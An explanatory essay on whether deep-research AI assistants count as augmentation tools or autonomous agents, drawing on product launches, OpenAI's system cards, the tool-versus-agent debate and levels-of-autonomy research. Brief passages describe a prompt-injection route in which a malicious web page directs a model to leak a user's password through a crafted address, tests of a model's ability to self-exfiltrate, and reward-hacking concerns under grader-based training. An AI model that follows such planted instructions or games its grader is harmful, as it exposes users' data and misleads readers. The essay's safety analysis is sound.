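# Deep-research assistants: augmentation tools or autonomous agents?

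## What deep-research assistants do and why their classification is disputed

A deep-research assistant is an AI system that takes one request from a person, plans its own searches, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations, all without step-by-step instructions. A large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) does the work throughout. A run takes minutes, occasionally most of an hour. In December 2024, Google released the first product with "Deep Research" in its name, and OpenAI, Perplexity and Anthropic followed within about four months. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Research* (Xu and Peng, 2025) covers more than 80 commercial and non-commercial implementations.

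Most people agree on what deep-research assistants do but not on what to call them. Google's announcement, *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024), calls its version both a "personal AI research assistant" and an "agentic feature". In this field, an agent is a system that picks its own next steps and uses tools to carry them out. Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025) likewise describes its Claude model as a "collaborator" that "operates agentically". The distinction hardly matters to a casual user, but it matters a good deal to people who want AI that strengthens human judgement to arrive before AI that acts on its own, because they have to decide which kind these products are.

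### One run, from request to report

When OpenAI launched its deep-research assistant, it published step-by-step traces of a few runs. One, in *Introducing deep research* (2025), begins with a researcher who wants to start measuring how glassy polymers take up mixtures of gases. The researcher asks how this differs from the uptake of a single gas, and asks about the "dual-mode" model that chemists use to describe such uptake.

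Some systems ask the user a clarifying question at this point. Google's drafts a multi-step plan, which the user can revise or approve before the research starts. Without such a pause, the system chooses an approach and starts searching.

It sends a query to a search engine, gets back a ranked list of results, and opens the pages that look useful. In the polymer run it went after a PDF on nature.com, considered a repository at the University of Texas at Austin as another way to get the text, and later tried a database of the US Environmental Protection Agency. After each page there is a choice to make: search again, open something else, or stop and write. The system reworded its search partway through because the results were off target. Then it laid out the sections, picked a handful of sources to cite, fixed its notation for the equations and wrote the report. OpenAI put the time saved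 at four hours. (OpenAI also picked the example, and the trace consists of short summaries, so it is better evidence for the order of the steps than for the reasons behind them.)

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) explains in more detail how such a system works. A lead agent writes a plan and saves it to memory, because the model can lose earlier text once a run passes 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then starts several subagents, typically three to five, which search in parallel, each on its own part of the question. Each subagent checks its results for gaps and writes its next query to fill them. When the subagents report back, the lead agent either orders more research or ends the search. After the report is written, a separate citation agent goes through it and the source documents and marks which passage supports which claim.

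Anthropic's engineers found that early versions of their research assistant had trouble judging when to stop, starting 50 subagents for simple queries or searching the web endlessly for nonexistent sources. They added rules of thumb to the agents' instructions: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. The developer therefore partly decides when the assistant stops, in advance and for all users.

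### The same loop in symbols

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, boil all this down to very little. The user supplies a question *q*. The system has three actions:

*A* = {search, fetch, stop}

A search returns the top *k* results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text. A fetch returns the content of one page. By alternating between the two, the system builds up a body of evidence *D* = {*d*₁, …, *dₙ*}. Once it stops, it writes the report:

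*r* = *f*(*q*, *D*)

where *f* is the language model. Yu and colleagues judge *r* on three counts: whether *D* supports it, whether it reconciles the sources in *D* with one another, and whether it does everything *q* asked for. A good report needs all three together.

In this scheme, the user only writes *q*. The system decides how to word each query, which pages to open, when there is enough evidence, and what part of *D* ends up in *r*. Approving a plan, as Google's users can, amounts to writing a longer *q* before the loop begins. Real products give the user a bit more control than the scheme does. OpenAI's accepted uploaded files from the start, and since February 2026 its users can restrict searches to sites they trust and interrupt a run to redirect it.

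Those in-between choices determine what goes into *D*. The first test above only compares *r* with *D*, so a report that faithfully repeats a bad page can pass. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms (sites written to rank high in search results) over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs, though no user had asked for this. Each choice also depends on earlier ones. In Yu and colleagues' description of closely related systems that search for a single fact, every action depends on the question and the whole history of earlier actions and results, so the contents of a page opened at step three can influence what the system does at step four.

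None of the three actions is meant to change anything in the outside world. This is true of the simple model, but products depart from it as soon as someone connects more tools.

### The main products

In *Introducing Perplexity Deep Research*, Willison (2025) compared the first three launches and judged that the products "all do effectively the same thing". Willison, a programmer sceptical of "agents" in general, had made an exception for coding and research, arguing that language models could already use search tools and come up with a fairly obvious research plan.

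Perplexity, an AI search company, was the third to launch and offered its version free for up to five queries a day, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has its own ‘Deep Research’ tool now too* (2025). Anthropic was fourth with Research. Two weeks later it added a longer-running mode, according to its *Claude can now connect to your world*.

| Product | Launch | Running time as advertised | Source |
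|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini Deep Research | 11 December 2024 | "a few minutes" | Citron |
| OpenAI, deep research | 2 February 2025 | 5 to 30 minutes | OpenAI |
| Perplexity, Deep Research | 14 February 2025 | about 2 to 4 minutes | Engadget |
| Anthropic, Research | 15 April 2025 | "minutes" | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Research (advanced mode) | 1 May 2025 | mostly 5 to 15 minutes, up to 45 | Anthropic |

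These figures come from the makers and may be too favorable. In *Thoughts on Perplexity Deep Research, after 24 hours of heavy use*, the blogger uzyn found that Perplexity's version often took 5 to 20 minutes. But this was one user's experience in the first days after launch, when demand may have slowed the service.

Google has since let developers embed its research loop in their own applications (*Build with Gemini Deep Research*). In April 2026, *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) presented two successors as "autonomous research agents". Citron had described plan review as a normal part of every run, but in the developer version, research starts immediately unless the developer turns on plan review (*Gemini Deep Research agent*).

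### Augmentation, autonomy and agency

People use three words loosely in this argument, and it goes better if each has one meaning.

*Augmentation* is a use of AI that improves a person's judgement and decisions while leaving both to that person. A report containing invented facts doesn't meet this definition, because the reader still makes the decision but makes a worse one. OpenAI warned at launch that its product sometimes invented facts and often failed to convey how uncertain its claims were. Because augmentation depends on how a report is used, the same report can augment a chemist who reads it critically but not a colleague who forwards it unread.

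*Autonomy* is how much a system's design lets it do without its user's involvement. A developer can raise or lower it without changing the underlying model, as Google's plan setting shows.

*Agency* is what a system is able to do in its environment, given the tools it has.

In February 2025, OpenAI's deep research was fairly high on autonomy and low on agency. It ran for up to half an hour while the user did something else, but it could only browse, read uploaded files and run Python code to analyse data and draw graphs. Claude connected to Jira, a program that companies use to track tasks, is the reverse. A user types one instruction and Claude creates a batch of new entries in the company's tracker. This involves very little unsupervised work, but it changes records that other people rely on, which deep research did not do.

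OpenAI made a similar distinction when it contrasted deep research, which investigates, with its Operator product, which "can take real-world action". Google has been less careful. According to The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents*, the company said that connections to outside tools turn its research agent from a pure web searcher into a full autonomous agent. On the definitions above, extra tools raise agency but don't change autonomy unless the developer also removes the user from the process.

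Academic definitions don't settle the dispute either. Xu and Peng define deep research by three features: automated knowledge discovery, automation of the whole workflow, and better collaboration between humans and AI. They include any system that has two of the three, so a system could qualify without any collaborative feature. But when they explain why an ordinary chatbot doesn't qualify, they first cite its lack of "autonomous workflow capabilities", which suggests that autonomy matters more in their definition than the two-out-of-three rule implies.

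Both "assistant" and "agent" can be accurate names for a deep-research system. It resembles an assistant in that a person asks the question and a person usually reads the answer, but between those steps it makes a series of choices without human involvement, as an agent does.

### What hangs on the label

If deep research counts as augmentation, it is an obvious candidate for a foundation that funds only tools that strengthen human judgement. But OpenAI trained its system by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with rewards for success) to plan, browse and backtrack over many steps, and an agent that books flights or edits databases needs those skills too. OpenAI also planned from the start to combine deep research with Operator. The foundation might therefore speed up the development of the autonomous agents it wanted to come later. How much of the skill carries over is an empirical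 question, and a funder who thinks most of it does has reason to be wary of the whole category.

A legislator who wants autonomous agents to pass a safety test before release probably has in mind systems that spend money or send messages. If the law defines these agents as systems that run without supervision, it also covers a deep-research assistant that reads web pages for twenty minutes and produces a document. If the law defines them by their ability to act, it excludes the same assistant, perhaps until someone connects it to a company's email.

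In at least one case, a developer based its safety testing on what a system could do rather than how it was labeled. OpenAI ran additional tests on deep research because it could browse the web, and added safeguards afterwards. The tests would have made equal sense for a product marketed as an assistant.

Advice about using these assistants also depends on the task, not only on the product's name. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI across all of scientific work up to June 2026 and concludes that collaboration under human control is the most credible way to deploy it. The survey places deep-research agents in literature review. It finds AI strong at tasks grounded in retrieved material but unreliable at judging what is new or scientifically sound. Someone following this advice would let a system gather papers but would not let it decide from them which experiment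 deserves a year of work.

One word can't carry all of this. Four questions get further, and one can put them to any system:

1. Who sets the goal, and who sets the subgoals? A subgoal is an intermediate aim that the system chooses for itself while pursuing the request. The polymer researcher set the goal, and trying the environmental agency's database was a subgoal. The goal can slip as well: Yu and colleagues list "goal drifting" among the typical failures, where the material piles up and the report wanders away from the instructions.

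2. How long does it run? Running time means clock time between a human input and the system's next stop, which is a different quantity from the hours a person would have needed. Developers have a reason to lengthen it, since OpenAI found that its model did better the more it browsed.

3. What can someone undo, and at what cost? A read-only system has tools to fetch and read material and none meant to change anything outside its own workspace, so it ought to leave little to undo. With write access, meaning permission to change files, accounts or web forms elsewhere, it depends on the step. A person can delete a mistaken entry in a task tracker. An email, once someone has read it, is out.

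4. Who checks the result? Human review means that a person checks the output before anything depends on it. Citations make such a check possible, and how often they hold up varies, but nothing about a list of links obliges anyone to click on them. In an application built on Google's developer version, the first reader of the report may well be another program.

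## OpenAI's deep research of February 2025

Three weeks after launching deep research, OpenAI published a system card, its own account of how it built and tested the model and what risks it found. Outsiders can't rerun many of the tests, but the card describes the training and tools in some detail. It also includes a risk rating for "model autonomy" that seems, at first sight, to settle whether the product is an assistant or an agent.

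### Training and tools

The model was an early version of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the model learned through reinforcement learning on browsing tasks made for the purpose how to search, click, scroll, interpret files, run Python and combine information from many websites. A second model graded each response against a known answer or, for open-ended tasks, a rubric listing points for judging the response.

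With *q* for the question and *r* for the report, as before, call the grade *R*(*q*, *r*). Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters *θ*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the average grade over many tasks:

max over *θ* of E[*R*(*q*, *r*)]

This is the textbook form, and OpenAI may have used something more elaborate. In this form, grades apply to whole responses, not single searches. If OpenAI trained the model this way, a good grade made every choice in the run a little more likely next time, including the wording of the third query and the decision to stop reading, so nobody at OpenAI had to work out what a good third query looks like. The user picks *q*, but OpenAI's rubrics had already shaped what the model treats as a good *r*.

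The tools were fairly narrow. Python ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, so the model couldn't use code to contact other computers. OpenAI also barred the model from building arbitrary web addresses and visiting them. The reason has to do with how addresses work: one can append text to an address, and whoever runs the site receives it. A malicious page could therefore instruct the model to open an address with the user's password at the end, and a step that looks like reading would send the password out. (OpenAI also trained the model to resist such instructions, with good results in its own tests.)

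### What the autonomy rating measured

OpenAI rates its models as Low, Medium, High or Critical risk under its Preparedness Framework. In early 2025, the framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI could release a model only if the model's rating was Medium or lower with safeguards in place.

OpenAI rated deep research Medium risk in every category. In cybersecurity, where no OpenAI model had reached Medium before, it solved 47% of professional-level hacking puzzles without browsing. OpenAI also concluded that it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It wrote persuasive arguments, although OpenAI thought it too slow and expensive for mass campaigns.

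The autonomy rating is the odd one, because deep research reads sources and writes a report, yet it ranked above Operator, which can spend its user's money. OpenAI had released Operator a month earlier. It uses a web browser with cursor and keyboard and can order groceries or book a table. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) rates its model autonomy as Low.

This is because of the tests OpenAI used. It defined the category as a model's ability to "self-exfiltrate" (copy itself out of its developer's control), improve itself or acquire new resources. It judged deep research mostly on programming and machine-learning tasks, and Operator on tasks about acquiring money and computing power.

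| Task | Deep research | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Fix reported problems in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 68% | not reported |
| Reach at least a bronze medal in machine-learning contests (MLE-bench) | 11% | not reported |
| Register with a cloud provider and start a powerful rented machine | not reported | 60% |
| Create a Bitcoin wallet | not reported | 10% |
| Set up a server that runs a small language model | no separate figure | 0% |

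The 68% earned deep research its Medium. Its poor results on real machine-learning research kept it out of High.

Operator failed because of simple errors in copying and typing text. It worked only from screenshots, and when it had to copy an access key or a Bitcoin address, it usually read the characters off the image and got some wrong. It also made typing errors in text editors and used up its time trying to fix them. GPT-4o, a chatbot model that OpenAI had tested on similar tasks, scored higher than Operator on five of the seven smaller tasks for which both have scores. Operator rented the machine in six of ten runs, but OpenAI's criteria required success on all the main tasks.

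These evaluations don't measure how closely a person supervises the tool. OpenAI ran its programming tests with tools that the deep research product doesn't have, including a Linux terminal, and MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours to work. The scores on SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench were the same with and without browsing. The product would presumably still have been rated Medium if it had asked for the user's permission before every search.

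Operator's rating didn't account for supervision either, because OpenAI ran the autonomy tests on the model before adding its safeguards. With the safeguards, the finished product asked for confirmation before making a purchase or sending an email, and in OpenAI's tests it did so in 92% of the cases that called for it. On email sites, it also paused when the user looked away.

Deep research also had more autonomy than Operator in the sense defined earlier. According to Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2 and real-time controls*, users of the original version complained that they couldn't change a request once the run had begun. Operator kept stopping to ask the user. The ratings also place deep research above Operator, but for an unrelated reason, so quoting "Medium for autonomy" as proof that deep research is an unsupervised agent misreads the category.

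### Karnofsky's tool AI

Long before anyone could buy an AI that only informs or one that acts, people were arguing about whether the first kind was safer. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a charity that hoped to make superhuman AI safe by giving it the right goals. He thought it had overlooked the easier option of building an AI that only informs.

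His example was Google Maps. It compares possible routes, scores them and displays the best one, and the user can take it or ignore it. He described such a tool as a program with two steps:

1. Calculate which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given a data set *D*.
2. Summarise the calculation for the user.

An agent takes the same first step, but then carries out *A*. Karnofsky argued that in nearly all software, programmers can separate the two steps and leave out the second. An AI far more capable than Google Maps could then be extremely useful without acting on its own, and it would have no reason to trick its user, because the program contains no instruction to maximise anything in the world.

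Karnofsky also considered an objection that fits deep research closely: a program may need more data to score its options, and collecting data is already a kind of action. He answered that a tool takes its data, *D*, as fixed, perhaps with a small set of safe, predetermined actions for adding to it, such as calls to Google's search service. If the tool needs more than that, it shows the user what data to collect and why. Developers could skip particular steps of human review once experience had shown that those steps worked.

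By this standard, the 2025 product is a borderline tool. It displays an answer and executes nothing, and the ban on invented addresses and the offline Python are the kind of limits Karnofsky had in mind. But the data set *D* isn't fixed. Most of the system's work is enlarging it, and the system collects more data without proposing to do so first. Karnofsky could reply that OpenAI had reached the later stage, where developers drop some of the review, but OpenAI got there quickly and relied mostly on its own tests.

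Karnofsky's second step, telling the user the result, is more problematic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the charity, objected in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that this step isn't trivial. Deep Blue, the chess computer, can recommend a pawn move, but its reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A program has to select what to show, and if it selects for the effect on the reader, it is optimising the reader too. A commenter in the thread *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* defended the distinction by specifying that a tool searches for the best answer separately from the best way to present it.

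OpenAI's training, as the card describes it, doesn't separate the findings from their wording. The grader sees both in one response, so a claim that sounds better supported than it is could earn a higher grade if the grader misses the problem. The card offers no evidence that the model learned to exploit this. Karnofsky's best defence of the finished product would probably be that no grader scores it when a customer uses it. But he was confident because a tool doesn't maximise anything, and training did maximise a score. A developer has to build the separation he relied on, and giving the finished report a single grade makes that harder.

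He also expected a tool to let people look into its reasoning. Users of deep research saw only a summary of the model's reasoning, written by another model, o3-mini.

### Branwen's reply

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen accepts that tools might be safer but argues that people won't stick with them. Part of the argument is economic. If human checking takes a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. If checking takes half the time, the limit is a factor of two, however good the machine gets. As the machine improves, its owner therefore gains more by removing the person.

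The other part concerns intelligence and applies more directly to deep research. Gwern argues that choosing what to look at is a form of action, and that it makes a system better at answering questions. In a simple example from statistics, a learner has to locate a boundary between 0 and 1 and can find out which side of it any given point is on. If the points arrive at random, the learner needs roughly 1/*ε* of them to locate the boundary to within *ε*. If it picks the points itself, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs only about log₂(1/*ε*). For *ε* = 0.01, that's about 7 points instead of 100. A research assistant that words its next query based on the last page it read is doing something similar, though real questions are rarely so simple.

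On this view, deep research was never a tool in Karnofsky's sense. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to choose its own data because its reports are better when it does, as one would expect from the essay.

The system card supports this only in part. On a set of factual questions about people, deep research answered 86% correctly and o1, an earlier reasoning model, 55%, but web access alone could explain much of that gap. Browsing made no difference on SWE-bench Verified. It appeared to help a lot in the hacking puzzles, but once OpenAI removed the runs in which the model had found hints or published solutions, the scores with and without browsing were within the margin of error. Browsing did help on virology questions whose answers weren't online, because the model found useful background. So choosing what to read seems to help mainly when somebody has written down something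 relevant. That doesn't refute Gwern, who also counts running a test or editing a file as a choice.

I think the best answer to Gwern is that the essay defines "action" too broadly to help sort products. Its list of actions begins inside the neural network with attention, the mechanism by which a model gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. If attention counts, nearly every current AI system is an agent, and the definition doesn't help anyone who wants to restrict agents decide where to draw the line. Fetching a page and buying a pair of shoes are both choices, but only the purchase changes what the user owns.

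The economic argument is harder to answer, but it predicts what companies will later do with a report-writer and doesn't show that the report-writer already acts on the world. The prediction is also open to dispute. Gwern's own reading list includes Eric Drexler's 2019 argument that specialised tools will win out economically.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) revive the idea of an AI that informs without acting, but they think developers would have to design it for that purpose and train it differently from the start.

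They treat agency as a matter of degree. It depends on intelligence, on affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and on goal-directedness, and they hold that an AI needs all of these to be dangerous in the way they fear. Their proposal, called Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence, cuts the affordances and aims to remove the goals. One component generates theories that would explain the observed data. Another takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y* and estimates

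*P*(*Y* | *X*)

which is the probability that *Y* is true given *X*. For each query there is a single correct value according to the theories, and training pushes the output towards it. A perfectly trained system would have no freedom to pick an answer for its effect on the reader. A real one would only approximate this, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

Bengio and colleagues would object to deep research mainly because OpenAI trained it by reward. Their worry is a version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Training for a higher grader's score makes reports more accurate and candid for a while, but with enough optimisation the score keeps rising while the reports get worse. Nothing in the system card shows that deep research had reached that point. Bengio and colleagues would also doubt that its affordances were small, because they think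 internet access greatly widens what an AI can influence. In its favour, they list limited actions and short planning horizons among the ways to reduce the risk.

One obvious reply is that a person with a question today can't use Scientist AI, which its inventors presented as a research plan. A better reply builds on their concession that someone could turn the non-agentic system into an agent by asking it what to do to reach a goal and feeding it the observations that follow from each action. A search loop works in nearly the same way. It involves asking the system which query would be most informative, running that query, feeding back the results and asking again. A literature assistant built on Scientist AI would need some such loop, and it too would end up choosing its own subgoals.

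But the difference in training would remain. A Scientist AI's estimate of how well the evidence supports a claim wouldn't depend on whether a grader liked the report. For a reader deciding how much to trust a paragraph, this difference may matter more than whether the system is an agent.

### The four criteria applied

The user set the goal, and the model chose the subgoals. It had learned how to choose them from OpenAI's training tasks and grading rubrics, so OpenAI indirectly influenced every run.

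Deep research ran for up to half an hour, which was short by the standards of the autonomy tests. But the user couldn't redirect it during a run, so a misunderstanding in the first minute could last until the report arrived.

OpenAI ran Operator, without safeguards, on 100 tasks resembling everyday requests and counted 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Eight were reversible within a few minutes. The other five were partly irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person, a wrong food order and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Deep research couldn't have made any of these mistakes because it couldn't send email, order food or set reminders. Apart from a leak of the user's data, its mistakes had no effect outside the document it wrote until somebody relied on them.

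Deep research left review to the reader. It linked sources next to its claims, but a reader also needs to know which claims to double-check, and OpenAI found a weakness there. In a test of social bias, some questions don't contain enough information for an answer, and the right response is that one can't tell. Deep research got 63% of these right, compared with 96% for o1 and 97% for GPT-4o. The test doesn't cover research reports, and training by reward can't fully explain the result, since OpenAI also trained o1 by reinforcement learning. Still, a tendency to pick an answer when the evidence leaves the matter open is bad in a research assistant, and it is worse because, as Gwern observed, people check a tool less the more they trust it.

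By these criteria, the 2025 product is closer to augmentation than its training would suggest, mainly because of the tools OpenAI left out.

### The mode in late 2026

OpenAI has since changed the model, the controls and the tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* reports that until February 2026 deep research ran on o3, with a lighter version on the smaller o4-mini. It also reports that OpenAI regards deep research as the first "AI agent" in ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 seems to be the latest model that OpenAI has publicly named for deep research in ordinary chat.

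The update of 10 February 2026 let users edit a plan before a run and redirect the run once it had started, according to the release note reproduced in Devicebase's *Updates to deep research* (2026). OpenAI's current help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, describes the plan as a normal stage of every run. Users can therefore influence the subgoals and correct a misunderstanding without waiting half an hour for the run to finish. Those who skip the plan and leave the run unattended have roughly as much control as they did in 2025.

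Deep research can now draw on connected apps, including document stores such as Google Drive and SharePoint and financial data services such as FactSet and PitchBook. OpenAI makes eligible apps available automatically where permissions allow. Deep research can read from these apps but not write to them, since OpenAI's help pages state that research "does not use app write actions". This limit resembles Karnofsky's separation of informing from executing, but it is a permissions rule that OpenAI could change without retraining anything.

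Alongside deep research, OpenAI has been building the agents that Gwern expected. In July 2025 it combined research with Operator-style browsing in ChatGPT agent. A year later it introduced ChatGPT Work, which it describes as "an agent for longer, more involved tasks". Work operates across connected apps and files, requests the user's approval for important actions and can run tasks on a schedule.

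Some weeks after that, OpenAI put deep research into Work and into Codex, its coding agent. Users there can steer the research as it runs and get the result as a document, a presentation, a spreadsheet or a website. They can also use GPT-6.1 Terra, a model that began rolling out on 26 October 2026 and is not available in Chat. Deep research in Chat is a read-only process that ends in a report, whereas in Work the request goes to an agent that may have permission to do something with the report afterwards.

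## One research request handled at five levels of user involvement

Between 2025 and 2026 OpenAI gave deep-research users more say over a run, but it also changed the model and the tools, so it's hard to tell how much difference the extra say made. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) avoid that problem in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* with a thought experiment that keeps the request, model and tools the same and changes only the user's role.

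The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The system can browse the web, click through programs, run code and write documents on a computer it shares with the user. The five levels are named after the user's role: operator (L1), collaborator (L2), consultant (L3), approver (L4) and observer (L5). The name "consultant" is confusing because the system consults the user. Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose the level on purpose, and that even a very capable model can work at L1.

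| Level | Plan | Sources | Subgoals | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | User | User, with suggestions from the system | User | User |
| L2, collaborator | System drafts, user edits | Both | Both, by agreed division of tasks | Both, in a shared document |
| L3, consultant | System drafts and redrafts on request | System, which checks them with the user | System, after asking for direction | System, following the user's stated wishes |
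| L4, approver | System | System, with logins from the user | System | System proposes, user confirms |
| L5, observer | System | System | System | System |

At L1, the user opens a search engine and does the research with the system's help. The system suggests queries, summarises reports on request, looks up literature on concepts the user highlights, and completes code once the user starts plotting data. The user judges which dataset is more reliable, without help unless they ask for it.

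At L2, the user and the system split the work. The system drafts a plan, and the user revises it so that the system reads the reports while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis. When the system hits a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. The user can edit anything the system writes and can take over if the system starts inventing references.

At L3, the user may no longer be able to take over, but can still comment and request changes. In the example, the user wants to see the research questions before any data analysis, so the system drops the last step of its plan. During the run, it repeatedly asks the user which areas of the literature deserve more attention and whether its references look reliable.

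The L4 system shows its plan but doesn't wait for comments. It asks for logins and for an access key to an analysis tool, and works around whatever it doesn't get. Before writing, it proposes a casual document in bullet points, which the user can accept or reject.

At L5, the assistant doesn't ask the user for anything. It writes its own research questions, downloads data from government agencies and earlier economics papers, analyses the data, changes its plan as it goes and rewrites the report several times. The user can read a log of this work or press an emergency off switch.

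"Economic impact" in the request could mean wages, productivity, investment or the price of electricity near data centres. At L1, the user chooses among these by deciding what to look up, while at L5 the system chooses, and the user may never notice that there was a choice. The user therefore sets much less of the goal at L5 than at L1, even with the same request. The difference is smaller for a more specific request, such as one that asks only about the wages of customer-service workers.

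### Gemini Deep Research and its editable plan

Feng and colleagues put Gemini Deep Research at L3, along with coding agents from Replit and GitHub, judging each product as it was in June 2025. They presumably chose L3 because users can revise the research plan before a run. Users do this by selecting "Edit plan" and asking for something more, according to Google's *6 tips to get the most out of Gemini Deep Research*.

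Users also have some control over the sources. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* explains that Google Search is on by default, but users can switch it off and limit the research to sources such as their own Gmail or Drive. This probably gives users firmer control than the plan does, because a plan to "review recent studies" still lets the system choose which ones.

The user then clicks "Start research", and the report usually arrives in 5 to 10 minutes. The user can leave the chat while it runs. Google's *Deep Research* says users can even turn off their computers, since Google's system keeps track of the run and can recover from a failed step without starting over.

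L3 looks a bit generous for Gemini, which consults the user only once, at the start, whereas the L3 system in the example returns to its user throughout the run. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with Feng as first author, calls Google's plan feedback "corrective rather than collaborative" and says that deep-research systems leave no room for the user once research has started. On that description, Gemini's user is a consultant for the first minute but close to an observer during the ten minutes that follow.

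Google's developer version has plan review off by default, so the user gets no questions after submitting the request. This puts it at or near L5. Turning plan review on would lower it by about two levels.

The consumer product has kept its plan step as other features changed. Citron (2025) pitched it to business customers in March 2025 as offering a plan "for you to modify or approve", and the later help page still includes the "Edit plan" button. Kumari (2026), in *Gemini app gets a dedicated Documents tab for Deep Research, Canvas*, reports that the web app gained a Documents section for finished reports in January 2026. This makes old reports easier to find but doesn't change who decides what goes into them.

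Google's bigger change in late 2026 was to another product, Gemini Tasks. Bonggolto (2026), in *Google just made its best Gemini agent free*, reports that this agent, which can shop and call businesses, became free in November. According to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026), it can find a product, look for discount codes and prepare the payment, and it asks the user to confirm before buying. The free version is available in more than 190 countries and territories but not in the EU. Gemini Tasks belongs at about L4 because its user is an approver.

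### Tools built for joint work

Feng, McDonald and Zhang list Cocoa, a research tool from the Allen Institute for AI, at L2. Working inside a document, a researcher highlights a question, picks one of several proposed plans, and assigns each step to the system or to themselves. They can run the steps one at a time, remove a paper the system found or add one it missed, and rerun everything that depends on the change. The plan therefore stays editable throughout the run, which is the main difference from Gemini's.

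Sixteen researchers in computer science and nearby fields, nearly all of them doctoral students, tried Cocoa in a lab study in late 2024. Each worked on two unfinished items from their own project notes, one with Cocoa and one with a chat window that ran the same underlying agent. The median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for the chat (*p* = 0.005), and nobody rated Cocoa lower than the chat. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness of the output didn't differ significantly, and the median for usefulness was 3.5 for both. The study didn't compare Cocoa with its most relevant rival, a system that shows an editable plan and then runs to the end, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge would have been a strong baseline.

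Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps, about a third, and accepted most as proposed. In interviews before the tool existed, nine doctoral students had said they wanted to do the higher-level reasoning themselves, so Cocoa assigned some of those steps to the user by default. In the lab, most participants switched all of those steps to the agent. Some were curious about what it would do, and one cited a lack of time.

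Seven of the sixteen then used Cocoa for a week on real projects. They kept more steps for themselves, including close reading, running experiments and identifying what was new about an idea. One participant often kept the last step because it concerned the project's main innovation and they didn't trust the agent with it. Seven volunteers are too few for a firm conclusion, but the shift suggests that people use the control they have when the result matters to them.

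*Into the Unknown Unknowns* (Jiang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes Co-STORM, a system from Stanford and Yale researchers that runs a panel discussion among several AI "experts" and an AI moderator, all of them language models that search the web. The user can watch or speak up at any time. The discussion turns to whatever they raise and continues if they stay silent. At the end, the user can ask for a report with citations.

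The moderator's job is to come up with new subgoals. It looks at information that the experts retrieved but didn't cite, and ranks each piece *i* by

cos(*i*, *t*)^*α* · (1 − cos(*i*, *q*))^(1 − *α*)

where *t* is the topic, *q* is the question that led to the piece, and cos measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Jiang and colleagues set *α* to 0.5, which gives both factors equal weight. The score is high for material that fits the topic but doesn't answer the question that turned it up. In a discussion of AI and the US economy, a page about electricity prices that appeared in a search about wages might rank well, and the moderator would use it to ask something nobody had thought of asking. Here the choice of subgoals partly follows a formula that one can read, which is rare.

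In a test of Co-STORM, 20 volunteers each researched two topics, one with Co-STORM and one with either Google Search or a chatbot that answers one question at a time from retrieved pages. The results exclude one volunteer who left no usage record. Seven of the ten who compared Co-STORM with Google Search preferred it, as did seven of the nine who compared it with the chatbot. Co-STORM's clearest advantage was in helping people find things they hadn't known to look for. Volunteers rated it 3.90 on this, against 2.70 for Google Search, and 3.78 against 2.78 for the chatbot. Differences in relevance weren't significant.

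This is partly evidence for involving users less. Users of a search engine or a chatbot have to think of every question themselves, whereas Co-STORM asks many of them, and participants said it took less effort. Four of the 19 noted that the chatbot followed instructions better when they had a clear target, and some users wanted more control over the discussion. People seem happier to delegate subgoals while they're still working out what they want to know than after they've worked it out.

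Feng and colleagues don't place Co-STORM on their scale, and it would be hard to do so because the user's role can change without any change in settings. A user who talks a lot is something like a consultant, while one who stays silent is an observer.

As of 2024, the Cocoa paper cites Elicit, a tool for literature research, among fully automated systems that plan and carry out literature reviews with much more agency than tools that researchers direct themselves. That puts Elicit at a different level of user involvement from Cocoa, and its name, "The AI Research Assistant", again doesn't help much in placing it.

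### Measuring the level

A product's help page shows which controls it offers, but a developer could exaggerate them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang therefore propose a test called an assisted evaluation. A tester sets a group of tasks and a pass mark *T*, and the system first attempts the tasks without help from a user. If it fails, a standby user provides the help typical of L4, such as approvals, and the system tries again. If it still fails, the user adds the feedback typical of L3, and so on down the scale. Once the system passes every task, the tester assigns a level based on a record of what the user did.

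If *sᵢ*(*ℓ*) is the score on task *i* with the help typical of level *ℓ*, the result is roughly the highest *ℓ* for which

*sᵢ*(*ℓ*) ≥ *T* for every task *i*

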